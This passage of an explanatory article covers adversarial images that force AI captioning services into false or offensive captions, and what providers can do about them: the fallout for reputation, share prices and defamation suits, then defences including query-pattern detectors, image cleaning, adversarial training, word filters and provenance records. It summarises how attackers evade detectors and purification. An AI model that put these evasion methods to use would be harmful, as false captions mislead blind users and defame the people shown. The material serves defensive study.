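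A history of similar crises makes the damage worse. Coombs advises an organisation with such a history to treat a victim crisis as accidental and an accidental crisis as preventable. Reporters tend to bring up that history. For example, a report carried by Michigan Public (2021) on Facebook's primates prompt also mentioned Google's gorilla labels and an obscene mistranslation of Chinese President Xi Jinping's name on Facebook a year earlier. If an attack forced a caption from Google's service, reporters could bring up the gorilla labels again.

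An adversarial image looks like product tampering. The provider can say that its service describes the original photo correctly, that an outsider altered the picture and chose the false description, and that the same kind of attack works on its competitors. No provider has a complete defence, so it's unclear what a careful company would have done differently. On this view, the provider isn't to blame for the false description.

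The opposing argument is that the provider knew about the weakness. Researchers published the first attacks on captioners in 2017, and some have since warned companies privately. Microsoft replied to Wu and colleagues that their attack on its captioning service had no security impact, and xAI didn't answer Zhang and colleagues. If someone later used the same method to produce a notorious caption, a journalist could report that the company had ignored a warning. The cause would still lie outside the company, but people would be less likely to accept that the company had no control. Similarly, customers often blame a company for weak security after a data breach, even though it was the victim of a crime.

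A well-known tampering case shows how blame can shift. In 1982, someone put cyanide in Tylenol painkiller capsules in the Chicago area, and seven people died. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, recalled the product, brought it back in tamper-resistant packaging and kept most of the public's goodwill. When a woman died from another poisoned capsule in 1986, the company stopped selling the capsules over the counter. After this second attack, it could no longer present capsule tampering as an unforeseen risk.

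A false caption is far less serious than a poisoning, but the same distinction applies. The provider's claim to be a victim is strongest after the first public attack, especially if it already had reasonable defences. The claim is much weaker if a similar image works a month later, or if the provider had dismissed a report of the same method. The lack of a perfect defence doesn't excuse a provider that ignores cheap partial ones.

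The theory also assumes that people know the cause. For those who see the caption but never the correction, the tampering makes no difference.

Jimenez Barreto and colleagues ran experiments on blaming others for an AI failure. They first showed 58 Americans a newspaper report about a company's chatbot failure that offered four possible culprits: the company, its customers, the chatbot and the developers. The participants disagreed widely about who was responsible. In a second experiment, 586 people read news stories about a fictional airline whose chatbot had failed. Each story named one of the four as the cause, and the airline then blamed its customers, with or without expressing sympathy.

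| Culprit named in the news | Airline's reputation, no sympathy | Airline's reputation, with sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.96 | 4.28 |
| The airline, the chatbot or the developers | 3.46 | 4.29 |

On this seven-point scale, an unsympathetic denial did less damage when the news had also blamed customers. This fits the theory, since an independent report of an outside cause made the company's denial easier to accept. When the denial expressed sympathy, it made no difference whom the news had blamed. A provider might therefore do better to acknowledge the insult to the people in the photo before explaining the attack.

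The experiment doesn't show that shifting the blame is a good strategy, because every participant saw the airline blame its customers. It didn't compare this with an apology, an acceptance of responsibility or silence. A customer who misuses a chatbot is also different from a stranger who tampers with a photo. A blind user who hears a caption that an attacker forced has done nothing wrong, and blaming users in general would make the provider look worse.

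### What happens to the share price?

Researchers who want to put a price on a scandal often use an event study. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the news, then compare this with what happened. The difference on a given day is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

R is the return on the company's shares, Rₘ is the return on the market, and α and β describe how the shares usually move with the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market falls by 1%, the model predicts a 1.2% fall in the company's shares. If they fall by 3% instead, the abnormal return is the difference, −1.8%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative effect.

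*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value on average, with larger losses at small firms and in recent years. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. A caption that describes a cake as a dog would count as an accuracy failure, while a racist one might count as a fairness failure, so the captions that cause the most outrage aren't necessarily the ones that worry investors most. Investors may take an accuracy failure as a sign that the product doesn't work, which bears more directly on future sales.

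*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) gives a much larger estimate, finding that AI incidents at five American financial firms led to an average short-term loss of 21.04%. With only five firms, one extreme case can dominate the average, and banks depend on customers' confidence in a way that a captioning service doesn't. The effect on the financial industry as a whole was 0.13% over three days.

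Even results from large samples can change with the method of calculation. In research on cyberattacks, which has far more incidents to study, standard calculations showed highly significant losses, but the overall effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for biases in the method.

For the biggest providers, an event study probably couldn't detect the cost of a caption scandal. If the shares of a company worth $2 trillion typically move by about 1% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, its value changes by about $20 billion on an ordinary day. A false caption that cost the company $500 million would lower its share price by 0.025%, which nobody could distinguish from normal fluctuations. A small company that sells an app for blind users is more exposed, because captions may be its entire business, but many such companies aren't listed, so they have no share price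 to study.

### What companies tell investors

Companies have warned shareholders about this kind of damage for years. In August 2018, Microsoft wrote in its annual report that AI algorithms "may be flawed" and that this could lead to legal liability and "brand or reputational harm". Alphabet, Google's parent company, added a similar warning in February 2019. Srinivasan and Abi also cite a 2017 survey in which 78% of chief marketing officers were concerned about the threat algorithm errors posed to their brands.

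Such warnings are now common. In October 2025, the Conference Board, an American business research group, reported that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. Reputational risk was the most common, at 38%, ahead of cybersecurity at 20%.

These figures show what companies think they should mention, but they don't measure damage. A company has good reason to list every plausible risk, because shareholders may sue if it omits one that later materialises. Oxford Economics notes that these disclosures tend to be generic and give little indication of how often incidents happen or how bad they are. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, argue that companies should disclose AI risks more meaningfully and draw lessons from the reporting of cybersecurity incidents. Until companies do, investors can't learn from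 a general warning about flawed AI whether an attacker has ever forced a caption, or what it cost the company.

### Defamation suits

A false caption about a real person could also lead to a lawsuit. Recent American cases over AI-written text give some idea of the cost, though none of those below involved an adversarial image.

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated text for a journalist saying that Walters had been accused of embezzling money. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI because the journalist hadn't believed the claim, ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could make mistakes, and Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered damages. The notices that TalkBack and Word attach to their descriptions might help a provider in the same way.

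Other plaintiffs have got further or have larger losses to claim. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over false statements that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta settled that August and made him an adviser on political bias in AI. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost contracts as a result and puts its losses at more than $100 million. A business that can show cancelled orders has a much stronger claim for damages than Walters had.

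The person named in a forced caption could sue the attacker, but the attacker may be anonymous or have no money. A suit against the provider might depend on whether it was negligent, in which case the dispute over a known weakness would matter in court as well as in the press. The provider would argue that an outsider caused the false statement, and the plaintiff would ask for every warning researchers had sent the company, along with its replies.

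## What can a provider do about it?

A provider can make captions forced by attackers rarer and less harmful, but no published defence reliably prevents them. Detecting near-identical queries can catch an attacker who builds an adversarial image by querying the service, but it does little against one who uses public models instead. Encoders trained on adversarial images resist both kinds of attack better than ordinary encoders, though many lead to worse captions for normal photos. A provider can also restrict which captions the service returns and respond quickly when someone reports a false one. Several of these measures make the captions less useful to blind people.

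### Spotting a search

An attacker who finds an adversarial image by querying the service has to submit hundreds or thousands of slightly different copies of one photo, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) therefore proposed storing past queries and comparing each new one with them. The best-known detector of this kind is Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) designed for image classifiers.

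Blacklight rounds the pixel values and turns each short run of neighbouring values into a code that nobody can convert back into pixels. It keeps a selection of these codes as the picture's fingerprint. If a new fingerprint shares enough codes with an earlier one, the service treats the query as part of an attack.

Take a picture with six grey pixels, rounded down to multiples of 50:

| | Pixel values | After rounding |
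|---|---|---|
| First query | 112, 64, 203, 31, 158, 104 | 100, 50, 200, 0, 150, 100 |
| Altered copy | 116, 58, 209, 37, 152, 97 | 100, 50, 200, 0, 150, 50 |

All six pixels changed, but only the last one rounds to a different number. Each picture has four overlapping runs of three pixels, and three of them still match.

In tests on classifiers, Blacklight usually detected an attack within its first 2 to 6 queries. The slowest case took just under 40 on average. When the service rejected every query that Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept trying. Switching accounts didn't help, because Blacklight keeps all users' fingerprints in the same record. A daily limit per account is weaker. With a limit of 200 pictures a day, a search of 1,900 queries would take ten days from one account, but an attacker with ten accounts could finish it in one.

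HardPatch should be easy to detect this way, because it leaves about 92% of the picture untouched. Ask, Attend, Attack changes pixels all over the picture, some by up to about 80 grey levels, so its copies would share fewer codes. None of the detection studies discussed here tested a search for captions.

Harmless users also send similar pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) mentions stills from a security camera. A viral photo can reach a captioning service thousands of times in slightly different compressed copies. Blind users may also photograph a medicine box repeatedly until the label is in the frame. Blacklight would probably not match those photos, since moving the camera changes nearly every pixel, but the 2019 detector might, because it compares embeddings. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms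 but misses more attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of such detectors can catch.

The service could return the caption it gave the first copy of a flagged picture instead of refusing the request. An attacker would learn nothing from small changes, and ordinary users would still get a description. But if the first copy were adversarial, everyone who later submitted the original photo would get the false caption too.

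This kind of detection works much less well against attackers who expect it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Query Provenance Analysis* that one such attack succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight. Their own detector reduced this to 4.08% by looking at the whole sequence of queries. It links each new picture to the most similar earlier ones, so an attack appears as a growing tree of related pictures, while ordinary queries are scattered. The false-alarm rate was 0.04%, so a service that receives a million harmless pictures a day would still flag about 400 of them.

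Lee and colleagues add a check on how the classifier's confidence changes from query to query. In an attack these changes are related, because the attacker bases each picture on earlier answers. The method detected every attack sequence in their main tests, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for a rival detector. A provider could try a similar check on a captioner's word probabilities, which it can see even if users can't, but these are much harder to compare than a classifier's confidence scores.

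These detectors hardly affect a transfer attack, because the attacker searches on their own computer and the service may receive the finished image only once. In 2020, Li, Shan and colleagues considered transfer attacks the lesser threat because their success rates were low, and suggested adversarial training as an additional defence. Since then, transfer attacks have reached success rates above 90% on several commercial models. Detection might still catch someone testing five versions of the same photo. It should also flag the 121 preparatory queries that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use, since covering one region leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. But if the attacker tests the images on another company's model, the provider never sees those queries.

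### Cleaning the picture

A service can also blur, compress or shift every picture before captioning it, which may destroy the attacker's pattern. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) shows why even a tiny shift can help. The encoder in the open model LLaVA-1.5 divides pictures into patches 14 pixels wide. In one example, moving an adversarial image by 3 pixels restored the correct answer, but moving it by 14 did not. A 14-pixel shift leaves each part of the pattern in the same position within a patch, so the pattern still works.

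Ai and colleagues tested HardPatch against several treatments. The table shows the average similarity between the model's answer and the attacker's target text across three tasks, including captioning. Unaltered photos score about 0.45.

| Model | No treatment | Smoothing | JPEG compression | Patch diffusion | Colour distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.835 | 0.748 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.777 |
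| MiniGPT-4 | 0.859 | 0.756 | 0.748 | 0.713 | 0.794 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.831 | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.709 | 0.770 |

Random rotation had a similar effect in a separate test on COCO photos, lowering the caption scores of four models from 0.80–0.84 to 0.76–0.78. Every average after treatment is below 0.8, the score that Ai and colleagues' program requires for success, though they conclude that their attack is robust to all of these treatments. The treatments removed 15% to 36% of the similarity that the attack had gained, so many answers probably still resembled the target. Without success rates, we can't tell how many attacks failed.

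Compressing images also makes transferred attacks less effective. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, JPEG compression lowered the untargeted attack's success rate from 16.6% to 8.4% on GPT-4o and from 12.4% to 8.8% on Gemini 2.0.

All of these tests overstate the protection, because the attackers prepared their images for a service without the treatment. An attacker who expects compression can compress the image at each step while crafting it and keep only the changes that survive. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on the open model Qwen3-VL in which JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but the rate rose to 53.3% when the attacker took the compression into account. Blurring and noise have the same problem. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a smoothing method seemed to protect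 a measure of the model's confidence from transferred images, but it failed in every tested case once the attacker prepared for it.

Earlier defences have an even worse record. Zhang and colleagues list three reviews in which researchers broke ten detection methods, seven of nine defences presented at one conference in 2018, and all thirteen defences in a later selection. A provider should therefore ask who tried to break a defence and how hard they tried before relying on its published success rate.

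SmoothShift combines a light blur with a shift, rotation or change of scale. On COCO photos altered by at most 4 grey levels, it raised LLaVA's CIDEr score from 15 to 102, close to the model's score of 115 on unaltered photos. The attackers in that test didn't know about the defence, but it still helped against attackers who did. The test was harsh in one respect, because the attackers had full access to the model. But shifting the picture may do much less against M-Attack, whose random crops already make its patterns work in many positions. Chen, Ouyang and Wu don't report testing SmoothShift against M-Attack.

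Stronger cleaning can damage small text. One method adds noise to the picture, then uses an image generator to remove it, ideally along with the attacker's pattern. The method normally shrinks pictures to 256 by 256 pixels first. When Lin and colleagues did this, a model's accuracy on questions about text in photos fell by 35.7 percentage points. At full resolution it fell by only 4 points, but the program had to clean each picture 20 times and take a majority vote. Each attempt took 1.4 seconds, so running all 20 one after another would take about 28 seconds, a long time for a blind person to wait for a description.

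### Training the encoder on adversarial images

Cleaning tries to remove the pattern before the encoder sees it. Adversarial training changes the encoder itself, so that the pattern has less effect. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, write the goal as

min over θ of max over δ of L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

Here θ stands for the encoder's weights, x for the pictures, y for their captions, δ for the changes to the pictures, and L for the error in matching the two. For a CLIP-type encoder, each training step works roughly as follows:

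1. The program takes a batch of pictures with their captions.
2. It alters the pictures, within the budget, so that the encoder matches them with the wrong captions.
3. It adjusts the encoder's weights so that the altered pictures match the right captions again.

The second step often adds five to ten times the normal amount of computing to training, according to Wang and colleagues. Earlier projects needed less because they briefly retrained a finished CLIP encoder on ImageNet. Two well-known encoders made this way are TeCoA, which uses the ImageNet labels, and FARE, which tries to keep each altered picture's embedding close to the original one. But these encoders became worse at describing ordinary photos, perhaps because ImageNet is much less varied than the web data that CLIP learned from. Wang and colleagues instead trained an encoder on adversarial images from the start, using about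 a billion pictures from the web. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared several encoders in LLaVA. The attackers had full access to the model and could change each colour value by up to 8 grey levels. The first two columns of figures show CIDEr scores on COCO photos, and the last shows accuracy on questions about text in ordinary photos.

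| Encoder | Captions, ordinary photos | Captions, strongest attack | Questions about text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121 | 2 | 43% |
| FARE | 109 | 18 | 31% |
| Adversarially trained on web data, same size as CLIP | 120 | 53 | 39% |
| Adversarially trained on web data, larger | 123 | 57 | 42% |

The larger encoder seems to lose almost no ordinary accuracy, but this is partly because of its size. The encoder that is the same size as CLIP gives a fairer comparison. It loses a little on COCO and more on text, and its CIDEr score on Flickr30k fell from 79 to 72. The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' claim of "little-to-no cost", since their encoder is also larger than the CLIP model they compared it with.

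Even the best encoder in the table loses more than half its caption score under the strongest attack. Training the rest of the model on adversarial images as well added little. With the CLIP-sized encoder, this raised the average caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 but lowered the score on ordinary photos from 96.1 to 92.1. With an ordinary encoder, the same training lowered both scores.

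The results on forced sentences matter more for reputation. Wang and colleagues tried to force six sentences, including "You are too stupid", on ten photos each, again with full access to the model. At a maximum change of 4 grey levels, the attack always succeeded against ordinary LLaVA and never against the versions with adversarially trained encoders. At 16 levels, it succeeded 65% of the time with FARE, 27% with TeCoA, and 3% (2 of 60 attempts) with their own best model, which never produced the insult. That model's captions still got worse. When the target was a sentence about vaccines being dangerous, the caption score fell from 108 at 4 levels to 52 at 16, so a blind user would have received a poor description even though the attacker's sentence didn't appear.

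Outsiders have less access to the model than the attackers in these tests, so a robust encoder should resist their attacks better. But nobody appears to have published a test of M-Attack-V2 or O-Attack on these encoders, and commercial providers don't say whether they use anything similar. A company that builds its captioner on someone else's model can't retrain the encoder, so it can only ask the supplier for test results.

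Methods for retraining existing encoders are also improving. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) uses full captions as well as adversarial images. It reports better resistance to attacks than methods that use only category labels, with a smaller loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

Blind users might notice a loss of accuracy on only some kinds of photo. On VizWiz, a test set of photos taken by blind people with their questions about them, LLaVA scored 43.7% with FARE and 43.6% with ordinary CLIP. However, many of the questions can't be answered from the photo, so a model can score points by recognising that it can't answer. The large loss on text is more worrying, because people often need a captioner to read a label or a sign. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), robust versions of CLIP also did worse than the ordinary one in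 most tests with natural variation in the pictures.

Ordinary mistakes can also damage a provider's reputation. Nobody had altered the photos in the Google Photos scandal. A provider that prevents a rare attack but makes more mistakes on everyday photos could end up with more scandals.

### Limiting what the service says

A provider can also accept that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. Declining to identify people prevents some of the worst captions, such as one that names an innocent person as a drug dealer, but the service has to apply this rule consistently. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 followed it for the article about a drug arrest, then named Musk in an article about another man's death. The rule also deprives blind users of information that sighted people get at a glance, such as which politician is in a news photo. A service could still read out names printed in the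 picture and say where it found them, for example "the headline names Ahn Sung-ki". An attack on the whole screenshot might corrupt this reading as well, but text has been harder to attack than faces.

A filter for offensive words should check the finished caption rather than the image, because an adversarial image can also get past an image filter. Zhang and colleagues altered ten explicit photos in ten ways each, and two commercial nudity detectors classified the results as harmless. A list of banned words doesn't depend on image recognition. It would block the slurs that Parekh made BLIP produce, but not "four pigs lying on a sandy beach", which is an accurate caption for many photos. Banning all animal names would repeat Google's removal of its gorilla label.

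Word filters can also hide things that blind users want to know. If a photo shows a wall with a racist slogan, the caption "a wall with graffiti" leaves out the most important part. The service could allow an offensive word when the caption quotes text in the picture, and block it when the model uses it to describe a person. The service would need a reliable way to distinguish the two cases, and an attacker might try to make the model report text that isn't there.

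Zhang and colleagues suggest encouraging models to explain their reasoning, because long answers can reveal an attack. A blind user can't check the explanation against the photo, but can ask follow-up questions or send the description to a friend. Screen reader users have to listen to every extra sentence, so the service could start with a short description and offer the details on request.

The provider could also prompt its model to check whether each picture looks manipulated, since several models detected the noise when the ETH researchers prompted them about it. But nobody has reported how often this would raise a false alarm on grainy or heavily compressed photos. If the service refused to describe any such photos, blind users would lose many descriptions because of an attack most of them will never encounter. A warning followed by the description would be better.

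Labels such as "automatic description" inconvenience users very little and make clear that no employee wrote the caption. A similar warning helped OpenAI in the Walters case. But labels don't correct false captions, and users who hear the same warning before every picture will probably stop noticing it. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that platforms limit how far AI answers spread, or find ways to pass on retractions. For instance, if a provider withdrew a caption, a social network could notify everyone who had received it. That would help blind users, who may otherwise never learn that the description was wrong.

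### Proving where a photo came from

Some cameras and phones now attach a signed record to each photo. The most widely used standard, C2PA, stores a digital signature with information about the device and any edits made with software that supports the standard. Google's Pixel 10 phones add C2PA records to photos taken with their camera app. If someone changes even one pixel without updating the record, the signature no longer matches the picture.

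A valid record therefore shows that a particular device or program signed this exact file. It doesn't show that the scene was real, because someone can photograph a screen or a print. It also doesn't show that a model will describe the photo correctly.

A missing record shows almost nothing, because most existing photos have none, many websites remove records when they process uploads, and an attacker can delete them. A captioning service that refused pictures without a record would be useless to most blind people. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe such checks only as a hypothetical solution.

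Records would be more useful after an attack. If the family in the invented beach example had kept the signed original, the provider could show that the circulating file differed from it and that the service described the original correctly. But if the attacker took the photo and never published the original, the provider would have nothing to compare the circulating file with.

### Handling reports

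Google and Microsoft both reward researchers who report security flaws, but a caption forced by an attacker fits neither company's programme well. Under its 2023 criteria for AI products, Google accepted adversarial inputs if they could reliably fool a security control in a way an attacker could exploit. It excluded wrong outputs that offered no realistic route to harm. In October 2025, Google opened a separate reward programme for AI, which focuses on problems such as stolen data and unauthorised actions. The programme excludes objectionable content in a model's answers, which Google asks people to report through the product.

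Microsoft's guide to rating AI vulnerabilities lists adversarial inputs as a type of flaw, under "input perturbation". But the rating depends on the security impact, and Microsoft told Wu and colleagues that their attack on its captioning service had none. Under either company's rules, a caption that insults a family would probably count as a content problem.

This distinction makes sense for deciding whom to pay, but someone still has to deal with the report. The ETH researchers wrote to xAI through its public channel for security reports on 3 February 2026 and had received no reply when they published in May. A provider could send such reports to the team that handles harmful content, confirm receipt, and record which model versions it tested. If a reported caption later caused a scandal, the provider could show that it had taken the warning seriously.

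Once someone reports an adversarial image, the service could also use fingerprints to find close copies and withhold their captions until an employee has checked them. Blacklight's fingerprints might miss a copy that a social network has resized, so the provider would need a method that tolerates such changes. Withholding captions this way would not stop the first false caption, but it could prevent hundreds more from the same image.

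### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks or a perturbation budget.

An ordinary captioning service doesn't fall under Article 15, because describing pictures is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, which include certain systems in employment, education, policing and biometrics. A captioner could become high-risk through what it does or where a customer uses it. For example, a service that identifies strangers by comparing their faces with a database could count as remote biometric identification. One that infers people's emotions from their faces could also qualify, although mentioning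 a smile would not be enough.

The company that supplies the model behind the captioner may have separate duties. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models against cyberattacks. But this testing is meant to find very large-scale risks, such as serious threats to public safety, and a false caption on a holiday photo is very unlikely to count as one.
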